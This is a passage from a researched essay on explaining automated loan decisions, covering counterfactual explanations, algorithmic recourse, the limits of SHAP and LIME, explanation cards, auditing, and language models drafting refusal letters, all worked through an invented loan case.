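Here b is a constant and each g is a curve showing how many points a feature adds at each value. Extra savings could then add many points up to 5,000 euros and few beyond that, and anyone could still read the points from a chart. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven other common methods on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability for data in tables.

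These are averages over public datasets, which are usually much smaller than a large bank's records. A bank might still lose some accuracy, and even a small loss matters across a million decisions. Some of the extra errors would be rejections of applicants who would have repaid. A readable model also takes more work to build, and it stops being readable if it has hundreds of curves. The evidence justifies asking a lender to test a readable model before claiming that it needs an opaque one, though it does not show that every lender could switch without drawbacks.

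A bank that lists reasons still has to choose them, even if its model is readable. The first reason in the table depends on the baseline, although anyone can read the loan rule. But with a readable model, the bank does not have to rely on a list. It can show the applicant the whole calculation, as SCHUFA does with its twelve criteria, and she can compare herself with anyone she likes.

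## Explaining a decision by what would have changed it

A list of reasons shows the applicant in the invented loan case what lowered her score, but not how close she came to getting the loan. A counterfactual explanation can show this. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed using such explanations for automated decisions. In their example, a lender turns down someone who earns £30,000 and tells them that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. They argued that these explanations can help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, and that a company can provide them without explaining how its model works internally.

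### The nearest different result

Many changes would have got the applicant her loan, and most of them make useless explanations. A million euros in savings would have done it, for example. Wachter and colleagues therefore search for an invented person, x′, who gets the result the applicant wanted but otherwise resembles her, x, as closely as possible. The search minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

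Here y′ is the target score, 20 in the loan case, and d is the distance between the applicant and the invented person. The left-hand term penalises scores that miss the target, and d penalises changes to the applicant's data. The software solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ (lambda) until the invented person's score is close enough to the target. The search works like training, except that it adjusts the data instead of the model.

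The distance needs a common scale, because a year in a job and 1,000 euros of savings are not directly comparable. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by the feature's typical spread and add up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k. To find it for income, the bank takes the median income, works out how far each applicant's income is from it, and takes the median of those distances. If five applicants earn 25, 32, 38, 48 and 70 thousand euros, the median is 38, the distances are 13, 6, 0, 10 and 32, and the median distance is 10. It would still be 10 if the highest earner made 700 thousand, so a few extreme cases cannot distort the scale.

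Suppose the bank uses spreads of 10 for income, 3 for savings, 0.5 for missed payments and 3 for years in the job. The table gives the smallest change in each feature that would have been enough by itself to change the decision.

| Change | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Savings of 6,000 euros instead of 3,000 | 20 | 3 / 3 = 1.0 |
| Income of 44,000 euros instead of 32,000 | 20 | 12 / 10 = 1.2 |
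| No missed payment instead of one | 24 | 1 / 0.5 = 2.0 |
| Eight years in the job instead of two | 20 | 6 / 3 = 2.0 |

The nearest change is to savings alone. Adding 1,500 euros in savings and 6,000 euros in income would also give a score of 20, but the distance would be greater, at 1.1. This is why adding up absolute changes tends to favour short explanations. If the bank squared each scaled change before adding them up, the nearest invented person would have about 3,200 euros more income, 1,100 euros more savings, seven more months in the job and 0.84 missed payments.

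Wachter and colleagues got similarly nonsensical explanations for a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They searched for the smallest changes that would have given each of five students an average prediction. With plain squared distances, the search assigned students fractional or negative values for race, which the data coded as 0 or 1. Once the researchers allowed only 0 or 1, the search changed one student's earlier grade average from 3.7 to −1.6, because grades have a narrow range and even large changes to them counted as small. With the scaled distance above, the search changed only exam scores and, for two black students, race.

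The scale still depends partly on the bank's choice. The bank's average applicant has 0.4 missed payments, so at least 60 per cent of applicants have none. The median absolute deviation of that feature is therefore zero, and the formula can't divide by it. The bank has to choose its own divisor, such as 0.5, and if it chose anything above 1, removing the missed payment would become the nearest change.

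Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that even a scale calculated entirely from data is somewhat arbitrary. A year in a job might equal 5,000 dollars of income in one lender's data and 10,000 dollars in a competitor's. The two lenders could then give the same person different explanations, although neither figure measures how hard it would be for her to earn more or stay longer in a job.

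### Why savings and the missed payment can both come first

The missed payment accounted for 6 of the 18 points between her and the average applicant, and her savings for only 4. The counterfactual search doesn't use the average applicant. It finds the smallest change, by the bank's scale, that would have gained her the 6 points she needed to reach the cut-off, and that change is in her savings.

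Both answers are correct. The counterfactual does not imply that her savings were unusually low. With 6,000 euros, she would have had more than the average applicant's 5,000, and twice as much as people who narrowly qualify. The extra money would have made up for other weaknesses, including the missed payment.

Barocas and colleagues describe lists of principal reasons as justification, which people deserve because they should know what counted against them. They see counterfactuals as practical guidance. An applicant may not learn from the list alone that another 3,000 euros in savings would have been enough, or from the counterfactual alone that a missed payment counted against them.

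Wachter and colleagues argue that counterfactuals help people contest decisions by showing which data are worth checking, but a counterfactual does this only for the data it mentions. A bank that wants to help applicants find errors should therefore include the counterfactual about the missed payment, even though it is twice as far from the applicant's actual data as the one about savings.

### Choosing which changes to show

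Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several different counterfactuals, which their method can produce by starting the search from different random points. Deciding how many to offer is harder. In the loan case, each of the four changes would have been enough, and so would countless mixtures of them. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) divides counterfactuals into two basic forms. Those that give necessary reasons are concise but may not exist, while those that give sufficient reasons always exist but can be numerous. For most models, both forms are very hard to compute.

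Barocas and colleagues warn that each extra alternative also reveals more of the model. A letter with two or three alternatives reveals less and is easier to read, but the bank has to decide which ones the applicant needs.

Whether a loan applicant can act on this kind of explanation depends on what she can change. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of features: those that cannot change, such as race; those that can change but that a person cannot change directly, such as a credit score; and those a person can act on, such as a bank balance. Some features, such as age, can change in only one direction. The applicant can add to her savings, but she can only wait for her years in the job to increase, and she cannot undo a payment she actually missed.

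The invented person should also be someone who could exist. Suggesting eight years in the job makes sense for a 40-year-old but not for a 22-year-old, who would have had to start at 14. Software can reduce such cases by keeping the search close to combinations that are common in the data. Karimi and colleagues stress that this makes a result plausible but not necessarily feasible. Many people similar to the applicant may have a better credit score, but she cannot change hers directly.

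When a bank explains a decision, it should include facts that the applicant cannot change, even though it should leave them out of advice. In the law school experiment, the explanations for two black students stated that they would have needed a higher exam score and to be white. Although they could not use this as advice, it revealed that the model's predictions depended on race. Wachter and colleagues add that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. Barocas and colleagues warn that if a bank searches only among features people can change, it may hide the influence of a fixed characteristic and lead applicants to believe that the result was within their control. The bank therefore needs one search over all the features to explain the refusal and another over the changeable ones to give advice.

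### From a past decision to future action

A counterfactual changes one part of the data and keeps the rest constant. Keeping the rest constant is right for checking errors. If the bank removes someone else's missed payment from an applicant's record, the applicant's income and savings stay the same. Wachter and colleagues defend their method partly for this reason, and add that a causal model linking all the features would be hard to build and to explain to lay readers.

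When a person acts, however, several features may change together. Karimi and colleagues give the example of someone with a salary of 75,000 dollars and 25,000 dollars in the bank. The lender approves a loan if the salary plus five times the balance reaches 225,000 dollars, and this person has only 200,000. The nearest counterfactual is another 5,000 dollars in the bank. But suppose that people save 30 per cent of their salary, so a raise also increases the balance. The effect of a raise of 10,000 dollars then takes three steps to calculate:

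1. Work out how much of the balance the salary does not account for: 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500 dollars.
2. Set the salary to its new value of 85,000 dollars.
3. Recalculate the balance from the new salary: 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000 dollars.

The total is now $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, which is exactly enough. By the researchers' measure, saving the extra $5,000 directly would take about twice as much effort as getting the raise. Their method, causal recourse, searches for the action requiring the least effort that produces the better result once its side effects are included. They also prove that advice taken directly from a counterfactual is generally guaranteed to work only if the features a person changes do not affect any others.

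Karimi and colleagues compared nearest counterfactuals with causal recourse for 50 people in a German credit dataset whom a model had classed as risky. Following the nearest counterfactual took on average 39 per cent more effort when the model was a logistic regression, and 65 per cent more when it was a decision tree. For one 32-year-old man, the nearest counterfactual was to be six years older, while the causal recourse was to wait one year and borrow 800 dollars less. Nobody carried out the advice, and the researchers defined effort themselves and estimated the causal links with a simple linear regression, so the percentages illustrate the difference but do not measure how much effort real borrowers would save.

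Advice can also fail because following it changes something else that counts in the decision. Barocas and colleagues describe a borrower who follows advice to earn more by changing jobs and loses the credit for years with the same employer. In the loan case, the applicant would have been approved if she had earned 12,000 euros more a year. If she changes jobs to earn this much, her years in the job fall to zero and her score is 18, so the bank refuses her again. If she stays for two more years, a raise of 8,000 euros is enough. If the bank's letter mentions only income, she has no reason to expect either result.

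Banks seldom know the causal links well enough to calculate all this. According to *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), later work proved that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model, although knowing only which features influence which others is enough to find advice that will probably work. A bank that doesn't know even this can still add a warning: "This assumes that you stay in your current job and miss no further payments."

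### Who decides what good advice is?

Even with a perfect causal model, the bank would not know what else matters to the applicant. She may want to leave her job because a new employer offers better health insurance. She may prefer raising her income to raising her savings, even if the bank's scale counts that as the larger change, because a raise would help her in other ways. To give advice that respects her choices, the bank would have to collect information about her health, family and plans, which would invade her privacy. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox.

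They also question the assumption that moving further in the recommended direction always helps. A model might favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so waiting too long would hurt an applicant's chances. Günther and colleagues observe that applicants naturally assume saving more than the suggested amount will also work. Their explanation cards would show applicants whether this is true.

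The other assumption is that a decision has only two possible results. A lender that approves a loan also sets an interest rate, and the changes that would get an applicant an expensive loan may differ from those that would get her a cheap one. If the lender chooses which loan the explanation aims for, it can recommend the one most profitable for itself, and the applicant may not realise that she could have qualified for a cheaper one.

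Barocas and colleagues propose that lenders at least disclose how they generate their explanations, and suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's best interests, like the duty lawyers owe their clients. Disclosure is the easier reform and would reveal choices such as the spread of 0.5. Such a duty suits lenders less well, because a lawyer works for the client while a lender is the other party to the contract. It would be simpler to let the applicant state which rate she wants and what she is willing to change, for example through an interactive tool.

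### When the model changes before she reapplies

Lenders regularly retrain their models on new data, so a model may change before an applicant has finished following its advice. The advice itself can cause the change. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) imagine a company whose model for screening software engineers has learned that good candidates often have either a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A degree helps make someone qualified by teaching skills, whereas GitHub activity is mostly an effect of being qualified, and candidates can fake it with tools that post automatically. If many do so, the retrained model will learn to ignore GitHub activity, and candidates who followed advice to increase it will have wasted their time.

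The same could happen in the loan case. Suppose the bank tells many applicants to increase their savings, and they borrow the money from relatives for a week. The bank later finds that savings predict repayment less well, so it lowers their weight from 2 to 1. The applicant, who has actually saved 6,000 euros, now scores 0.5 × 32 + 1 × 6 − 10 × 1 + 2 = 14, the same as before.

König and colleagues simulated this process in five artificial settings and one based on college grades. They compared nearest counterfactuals and causal recourse with a third method, which recommends the easiest action likely to make the person qualified, not just accepted. They then retrained the model on data that included people who had followed the advice. In the college setting, the acceptance rate for those people fell by nearly 80 per cent with both counterfactuals and causal recourse. With the third method,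 the rate did not change in any setting.

The researchers deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, so the 80 per cent figure illustrates how badly advice can fail but does not estimate how often it does. They also constructed a case in which even good advice fails. If only weaker candidates need a degree to get in, and enough of them earn one, the degree comes to signal a weaker candidate. Still, advice that improves a person's real ability to repay or do the job is the safest kind, and it also benefits the lender or employer.

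Advice can go out of date even if the model stays the same. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) studies trends that change people's circumstances while they work towards a goal. Suppose the loan applicant puts aside 3,000 euros over two years, but rising rents reduce her savings by 1,000 euros a year. She then has 4,000 euros, and even with two more years in her job, she scores only 18. She could ask for new advice, but following it would also take time.

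Asking the person to change a bit more than necessary can help the advice survive small changes in her circumstances, but De Toni and colleagues prove that for any fixed margin, some trend will eventually overcome it. They instead forecast the person's situation at the time she expects to finish and search for advice that will work then. In their simulations this held up better under trends, but it depends on a good forecast, and rents and wages are hard to predict years ahead.

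### Advice that survives more than one model

Recent work on robust recourse looks for a single action that several models would accept. Developers often have a choice of models that are about equally accurate but disagree about individuals, and an update may replace one with another. Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, sets a budget δ for the person's effort and looks for the action that makes the lowest score from any of the competing models as high as possible:

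maximise over x the smallest of h₁(x), h₂(x), …, hₙ(x), subject to c(x₀, x) ≤ δ

Here x₀ is the person's current data, the h's are the models, and c measures the effort of getting from x₀ to x. The algorithm treats this as a game between two players. In each round, one picks the best action for a weighted mix of the models, and the other gives more weight to the models that the action satisfies least.

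In the loan case, saving 3,000 euros satisfies the original rule but not the retrained one, which gives savings a weight of 1. The nearest change that satisfies both rules is an extra 18,000 euros of income, at a distance of 1.8, compared with 1.0 for the savings. Removing the missed payment also satisfies both, with a score of 24 under the original rule and 21 under the retrained one, at a distance of 2.0.

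Robust advice therefore tends to demand more from the applicant, and sometimes no such advice exists. Jabbari notes that the budget may be too small, or that no data could satisfy all the models at once. In experiments on one artificial and five real datasets, larger budgets generally helped, while requiring more diverse models to agree could sharply reduce the success rate. Computing time is less of an obstacle. *ElliCE* (2026) finds advice that holds across many models that fit the data almost equally well, 10 to 1,000 times faster than competing methods.

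A lender can make robust advice easier to follow by limiting how much its model may change. *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* (2025) compares definitions of the model changes that advice must withstand. The price of recourse sometimes fell by several orders of magnitude when the definition allowed only more restricted changes. A bank that promised not to alter any weight by more than a small amount for a year could give applicants much easier advice and be just as confident that it would still work.

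### Should the lender honour its advice?

The Court of Justice's suggestion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* concerns the decision already made, so a lender that offers a counterfactual in response makes no commitment about a later application. Wachter and colleagues considered two ways to protect people who act on a counterfactual. The lender could freeze the model for that person's next application, or it "could contractually agree" to approve her if she meets the terms within a set period. Barocas and colleagues interpret Wachter and colleagues as arguing that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, but the passage quoted here presents a contract only as an option.

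There is a good case for some kind of promise from the lender. The applicant spends months or years following the advice, while the lender decides when to retrain its model and can estimate the effects far better than she can. A lender that had to keep such a promise would also think harder about what it recommends.

On the other hand, the lender may have learned in the meantime that people in her position often default, and a loan she can't repay would hurt her too. An unconditional promise would also reward someone who borrowed the savings for a week. These objections justify conditions and a time limit, but not a refusal to promise anything. The lender could promise a loan at a stated rate if, within twelve months, the applicant shows six months of statements with at least 6,000 euros in savings, stays in her job and misses no further payments. It would then bear the risk of a changing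 economy for a year, which is reasonable because it chose to give the advice. It could hardly make the same promise for advice that takes six years to follow, and it should tell her plainly that its criteria may have changed by then.

None of this applies to an applicant whose file was wrong. If the missed payment belongs to someone else, the bank should apply the original rule to the corrected data, even if it has since adopted a new model.

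## When an explanation misleads

A bank's explanation can be correctly calculated and still mislead the applicant, because she will use it to predict things the bank never told her. Günther and colleagues give the example of a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. Her bank refuses her a loan and advises her to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to raise her income to $55,000 and save $5,000 a year so that she can apply again at 34.

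### What the applicant takes for granted

Her plan works only if the bank's model behaves as she expects. She assumes that a balance above 14,000 dollars would also be enough, which Günther and colleagues call monotonicity. She also assumes that the advice will still hold when she is two years older and earns a little more, which they call the stability of the counterfactual. She may also assume stability around the input, meaning that the bank treats similar people alike, so a friend of about her age, income and savings would also get a loan after saving another 10,000 dollars.

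Whether these assumptions hold depends on the decision boundary, the line between the people a model accepts and those it rejects. Günther and colleagues drew this boundary for two models that predict whether someone in California has a high income. A single decision tree, which works like a flowchart, had a simple boundary, and all three assumptions held. A random forest of 20 trees, trained on the same data, had an irregular one. If a person worked more hours than the counterfactual suggested, the forest's prediction became unfavourable again, and the suggested change failed for someone who already worked slightly more hours. The counterfactual was correct for both models, so the person receiving it could not tell which kind of boundary they faced.

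The same thing could happen with a loan. If a few past borrowers with balances just above 14,000 dollars defaulted, a very flexible model might accept an applicant with a balance of 14,000 dollars and refuse one with 14,500.

Even the simple rule in the invented loan case does not fully meet the applicant's expectations. The nearest counterfactual, savings of 6,000 euros, would give her a score of exactly 20, which is the cut-off. If her income then fell by 200 euros, she would score 19.9 and be refused again. A neighbour who earns 31,000 euros but is otherwise identical would score only 19.5 after saving the same extra 3,000 euros. If the bank suggested savings of 7,000 euros instead, the applicant would score 22, and her income could fall by 4,000 euros without taking her below the cut-off. Saving an extra 4,000 euros would also be enough for anyone who now scores at least 12.

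People can also read too much into an explanation that looks wrong. Suppose it shows that the applicant would have had a better chance by asking for a larger loan. Freiesleben and colleagues show that even if she is right that a larger loan shouldn't help, this proves only that the model is inaccurate for someone with data close to hers. Similarly, if the bank would have accepted a near-identical person, its mistake may have been accepting that person. The applicant has a good reason to ask for a review, but she has not shown that the bank should reverse its decision.

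### What one explanation can reveal about a model

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines what a reader can safely conclude about a model from an explanation. Before the applicant learns her result, the bank could be using any decision function consistent with what she knows about its model. Her result rules out every function that would have given a different one, leaving a set A. The explanation then rules out every function in A for which it would be false, leaving a set B.

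The explanation is informative if B allows fewer possible patterns of decisions about other people than A does. For a random sample S of people, let A(S) and B(S) be the patterns of predictions that the functions in A and B can produce. The condition is

P( B(S) ⊊ A(S) ) > 0

There must be some chance of drawing a sample for which the explanation rules out at least one pattern that was possible before.

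An explanation can be faithful without being informative. "We refused your application because you scored 14" is faithful to the loan rule, but it rules out no possibilities for an applicant who already knows her score. If she knows that the score is a weighted sum, however, learning the weights tells her the bank's decision about everyone.

If she knows only that the bank uses a decision tree, which could be any depth, she cannot infer anything certain about its other decisions from SHAP values or an ordinary counterfactual. For any finite group of other applicants and any pattern of decisions about them, a deep enough tree could produce that pattern and still give her the same decision and explanation, because it can change its output in tiny regions without affecting anyone else in the group. No finite number of explanations would change this. The same limit applies to SHAP even on additive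 models, the readable kind in which each feature has its own curve, if those curves can be arbitrarily jagged.

SHAP values and counterfactuals become informative when the applicant knows that the bank's decision tree has a limited depth. Even for a complex model, a counterfactual is informative if the bank can guarantee that it is the nearest one, because the applicant then knows that the bank would refuse anyone whose data is closer to hers than the counterfactual is. The software available to banks searches for a close counterfactual but does not guarantee that it is the nearest.

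This test is strict, since it counts only what the applicant can rule out with certainty. Most lenders' models don't behave arbitrarily, and an applicant who assumes that more savings will help is probably right. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can help developers look for bugs, and they leave conclusions that are merely probable to future research. But a refused applicant, unlike a developer, can't test a hunch on the model. Better wording won't solve her problem either, because she lacks information about the model that the bank has to supply.

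### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues proposed explanation cards in 2026 to supply this information. Each card contains an ordinary explanation, the range within which it holds and a plain statement of what the reader may conclude from it.

For counterfactuals, the ranges follow from two definitions. Let x₀ be the applicant's data, x′ the invented person who gets the loan, and t the cut-off. The counterfactual is stable if there are limits l and u on either side of x′ such that

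f(x) ≥ t for every x between l and u

It is stable around the input if there are limits on either side of x₀ such that the bank refuses everyone between them now but would accept them after the same change:

f(x) < t ≤ f(x + (x′ − x₀))

Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual is informative about a continuous function if and only if it has at least one of the two kinds of stability. Monotonicity alone is not enough, because an applicant who knows that more savings would also work learns only about the very few people who match the invented person in everything except savings.

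One example card uses the South German Credit data, a public set of loan records with amounts in deutschmarks. The bank has refused an applicant with no savings and advises them to open a savings account and put 100 marks in it. According to the card, this works as long as the savings stay above 100 marks and the applicant does not open a checking account. Housing and other credit make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might change the result. The bank also refuses similar applicants under 26.5 years old for the same reason and gives them the same advice, according to the card.

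Few applicants would guess that opening a checking account could lead to the loan being refused, and someone visiting a bank to open a savings account might easily open both. A second card, for predicted income, suggests a master's degree and 32 hours of work a week, with a similarly surprising warning that the favourable prediction is guaranteed only if the person's education does not go beyond a master's.

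These examples come from decision trees, where software can read the ranges directly from the path that leads to a result. A bank could show an applicant that path instead. The case for cards is stronger for random forests and other models that people cannot read, but for these models the bank would have to find the ranges by other means. The ranges may be tiny, though the card would at least show that.

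### When the plot rises and the risk falls

Günther and colleagues also designed a card for SHAP, which divides a score among the features. In their example, a doctor uses a model that predicts heart disease. For a 43-year-old patient, the SHAP value for age is −0.22, and a plot of many patients shows these values rising with age. The doctor might naturally conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if this patient were older.

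The SHAP values for age rose with age among similar patients, but when the researchers increased one patient's age and kept everything else the same, the predicted risk fell. A plot of these values shows only age's share of the prediction, and a change in age can also alter the shares of other features, such as chest pain during exercise.

An invented model with two features, age and chest pain, shows how this can happen. Suppose being older adds 4 points of risk for patients without chest pain, who make up 80 per cent of the baseline group, and removes 1 point for patients with it. The average effect of being older is 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 3 points. With two features, SHAP averages this figure with the effect for the individual patient. For a patient with chest pain, being older therefore raises age's contribution by (3 − 1) / 2 = 1 point and lowers chest pain's contribution by 2 points, so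 the predicted risk falls by 1 point. Although every number is correct, a doctor who looks only at age's contribution would wrongly conclude that being older raises this patient's predicted risk.

This cannot happen in an additive model, because each feature's SHAP value depends only on that feature. For other models, the card adds two dotted lines to the plot, showing the largest and smallest change in the prediction when age changes among a group of similar patients. If the lines are far apart, the doctor should not use the plot to predict the effect of age.

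Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values become informative if the provider also guarantees that the values vary little among similar people. But this guarantee can be so weak that an informative explanation is still almost useless. For a patient with a score of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the permitted variations need only add up to less than 0.6. If they added up to 0.59, similar patients could score anything from 0.01 to 1.

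The researchers did not test the cards on readers. They leave it to future work to find out which conclusions people draw and whether the cards prevent mistakes. The proofs show that the statements on a card can be true, but an applicant may still skip the paragraph about the checking account.

### When methods disagree

A bank can choose among many methods to explain a decision, and these methods often give different answers. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists in the United States, 21 of whom had often seen methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Most of them meant that the methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or differed on whether a feature helped or hurt.

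The researchers used these complaints to define measures of agreement between explanations. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only those in the same position. In the loan case, if the baseline is the average applicant, the top two reasons are the missed payment and then income. If the baseline is the average approved applicant, they are savings and then the missed payment. The lists share only the missed payment, in different positions, so feature agreement is 1/2 and rank agreement is 0, even though both lists come from the same method and the same rule.

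Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including LIME, which fits a simple weighted sum to a model's results for invented people close to the real one. For a neural network trained on seven features from the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods tended to reverse each other's rankings of the features for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a German credit dataset with 20 features, and at least as strong for the neural network as for the simpler logistic regression. When the researchers showed conflicting explanations to practitioners and academics, 86 per cent of the responses relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or gave no way to resolve the conflict.

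Some of the disagreement in these 2022 experiments is harmless because the methods answer different questions. Disagreement becomes a problem when a bank gives an applicant one list and calls it "the reasons". *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something developers can control when they train a model. More agreement would make an explanation depend less on the choice of method, but it would not make the explanation true, since two methods can share a mistake.

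### Innocent explanations for discriminatory models

Developers can deliberately make explanations misleading. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that based their decisions about real people solely on race or gender. For most of the people tested, the standard versions of LIME and SHAP still ranked an innocuous feature as the most important, though LIME was easier to fool. Both methods test a model on invented people, many of whom resemble no real applicant, so the model can treat them differently from real applicants.

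The experiment shows that such deception is possible, but not that any lender has tried it. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a way to protect the two methods. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* cites further work on manipulation up to 2026, including a 2024 method for developing models whose explanations always look harmless. An organisation should therefore not treat a clean list of SHAP values as evidence that its model does not discriminate.

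### Choosing a convenient explanation

A bank doesn't need to tamper with anything to mislead an applicant. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings, such as a developer debugging a model, from adversarial ones, in which the two sides have opposing interests. A lender that expects a complaint has a reason to prefer an explanation that is hard to challenge, and it has plenty to choose from:

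- On the German credit data, an ordinary model had more than 100 counterfactuals for each person.
- Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another, for a typical applicant whom both treated alike. A lender can therefore influence its explanations through its choice of model.
- In an artificial example, a change of baseline group moved almost all of the SHAP attribution from one feature to another.

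Bordt and colleagues also found that an explanation can look sensible even when the model's decisions have no sensible basis. They trained one model to recognise breast cancer with 96 per cent accuracy and another of the same kind on random labels. The two models' SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart.

The bank in the loan case could omit the missed payment from its letter without stating anything false. If it compared the applicant with the average approved applicant, the first reason it gave would be her savings, and the nearest counterfactual also concerns savings.

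Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for meeting legal duties in adversarial settings. They wrote about a draft of the AI Act that did not yet contain Article 86, and before the ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Under that ruling, a letter that mentioned only savings would not be enough if software alone had refused the loan. The law can therefore limit how selectively a bank explains a refusal, as US rules on credit notices do by naming acceptable baselines. Regulating the choice between two equally accurate models is much harder, and Bordt and colleagues' objection remains strong for complex models.

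### Checks and their blind spots

An organisation can test its own explanations before it sends them, and an auditor can do so afterwards. Each check misses something.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the counterfactual's values into the model | Advice that would not have changed the result | A reason the letter leaves out, or advice that fails when something else changes |
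| Repeat the explanation with slightly different data | An unstable explanation | A stable explanation that is wrong, such as the same reason for everyone |
| Compare several methods and baselines | Reasons that depend on the choice of method | Which explanation is right, or an error that all the methods share |
| Compare explanations with the model's decisions about similar people | An explanation that does not match the model | A misleading choice among accurate explanations |
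| Test the model directly, for example by changing only gender | A direct effect of gender on the cases tested | Discrimination through related features, such as occupation |
| Inspect the code, settings and training data | Tampering with the explanation software | A single correct explanation, because there may be none |

Stability tests are easy to automate, and they matter most for methods that rely on random searches. Sovrano and colleagues gave SHAP 4 out of 5 for stability, but only 1 each to LIME and DiCE, a program that generates several counterfactuals.

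A consumer group could try to compare explanations with decisions by collecting refusal letters from its members. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) calculated how many cases this would take. They treat an explanation as a simple rule that should match the model within some region around the person. The auditor measures the share of explanations for which the rule and the model disagree too often about people in that region.

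Checking an explanation against other decisions requires finding enough people to whom it applies. Suppose an explanation applies to people who fall within the middle half of the range for each of 20 unrelated features. Only 0.5²⁰ of all applicants, or about one in a million, would qualify, so even a collection of 100,000 letters would probably contain no one else to compare. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that for models with many features, outsiders who see only decisions and explanations cannot verify that the explanations aren't made up. An auditor therefore needs more access to the model. Their proof covers LIME and similar methods but not SHAP, which does not define a region where each explanation applies.

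Bordt and colleagues argue that an auditor who can run the model should ignore the explanations and test the model's decisions directly. This is good advice for someone looking for discrimination, especially if the tests use real applicants' records, since Slack and colleagues' models behaved differently on unrealistic ones. It is less helpful to the refused applicant, who still needs to know what counted against her.

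Stewart proposes giving affected people a limited version of this power. They could change their own data, see whether the decision changes and use the result in an appeal, without seeing inside the model. In the loan case, the applicant could remove the missed payment and find that the bank would then have approved her, even if its letter had mentioned only savings. She would have to think of testing that entry, so she would first need a list of the data the bank had used.

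## Decisions made or explained by language models

A language model is a system that has learned from huge amounts of text to write replies to instructions. The bank in the invented loan case could keep its scoring rule and have a language model write the refusal letter from the calculated figures, or it could drop the rule, give the language model the whole application and ask whether to lend. With the scoring rule, the reasons exist before the letter is written, so the bank can check the letter against them, but there are no such figures if the language model decides. The Court of Justice's demand for an explanation of the procedure "actually applied" is therefore much easier to meet when the language model only writes the letter.

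### Writing the letter from the figures

The bank calculates the contributions, selects the main reasons, then passes them to the language model with the applicant's data, the cut-off and instructions on length and tone.

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested how accurately five language models explained predictions from SHAP values. They trained a random forest on each of four public datasets about credit, employment and education, and chose 100 people per dataset with an unfavourable result. For each person, the language models received the three features with the largest SHAP values, whether they had helped or hurt. The researchers then measured how often the text gave the correct value, direction (helped or hurt) and importance rank for a feature.

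| Language model | Value correct | Direction correct | Order correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

A wrong direction does the most harm, because the applicant may try to change something that worked in her favour. Even at 98.6 per cent accuracy, between 1.4 and 4.2 per cent of letters with three reasons would contain at least one such error, depending on how often errors occur in the same letter. A bank that refuses 100,000 people a year would send at least 1,400 such letters. Newer models will probably do better, but a bank that runs a small model on its own computers to protect applicants' data may be using a weaker one.

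These errors don't come from copying. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk Models?* (2026), Geng, Liu and colleagues had three language models repeat ranked lists of features for 500 borrowers and two scoring models. Only one of the 3,000 lists contained a mistake, with "Months" instead of "Years" in a feature's name.

The language model makes mistakes when it has to interpret the figures. Van den Bulck and colleagues call the most common kind a "plausible falsehood". In their employment data, one to five years of experience always improved a person's result, but GPT-4o mini presented it as a weakness in 37 of 39 cases, presumably because short experience usually sounds like a weakness. Of all errors about whether a feature helped or hurt, 86 per cent presented a helpful feature as a reason for the refusal.

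Some texts contained invented facts. For a third of the students, all three features had counted in their favour, so the language model received nothing that supported the unfavourable result. Two models then described strengths as risks, and students who had never failed a class read that they had "faced challenges in the past". The researchers were partly at fault because their selection did not remove features that had counted in a student's favour.

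The loan case shows how each kind of error might look, using the contributions from the bank's short reply.

| Error | Figure supplied | Sentence in the letter | Can a program catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | Years in job: +2 points | "Your short time in your job counted against you." | Yes |
| Wrong value | One missed payment | "You have missed two payments." | Yes |
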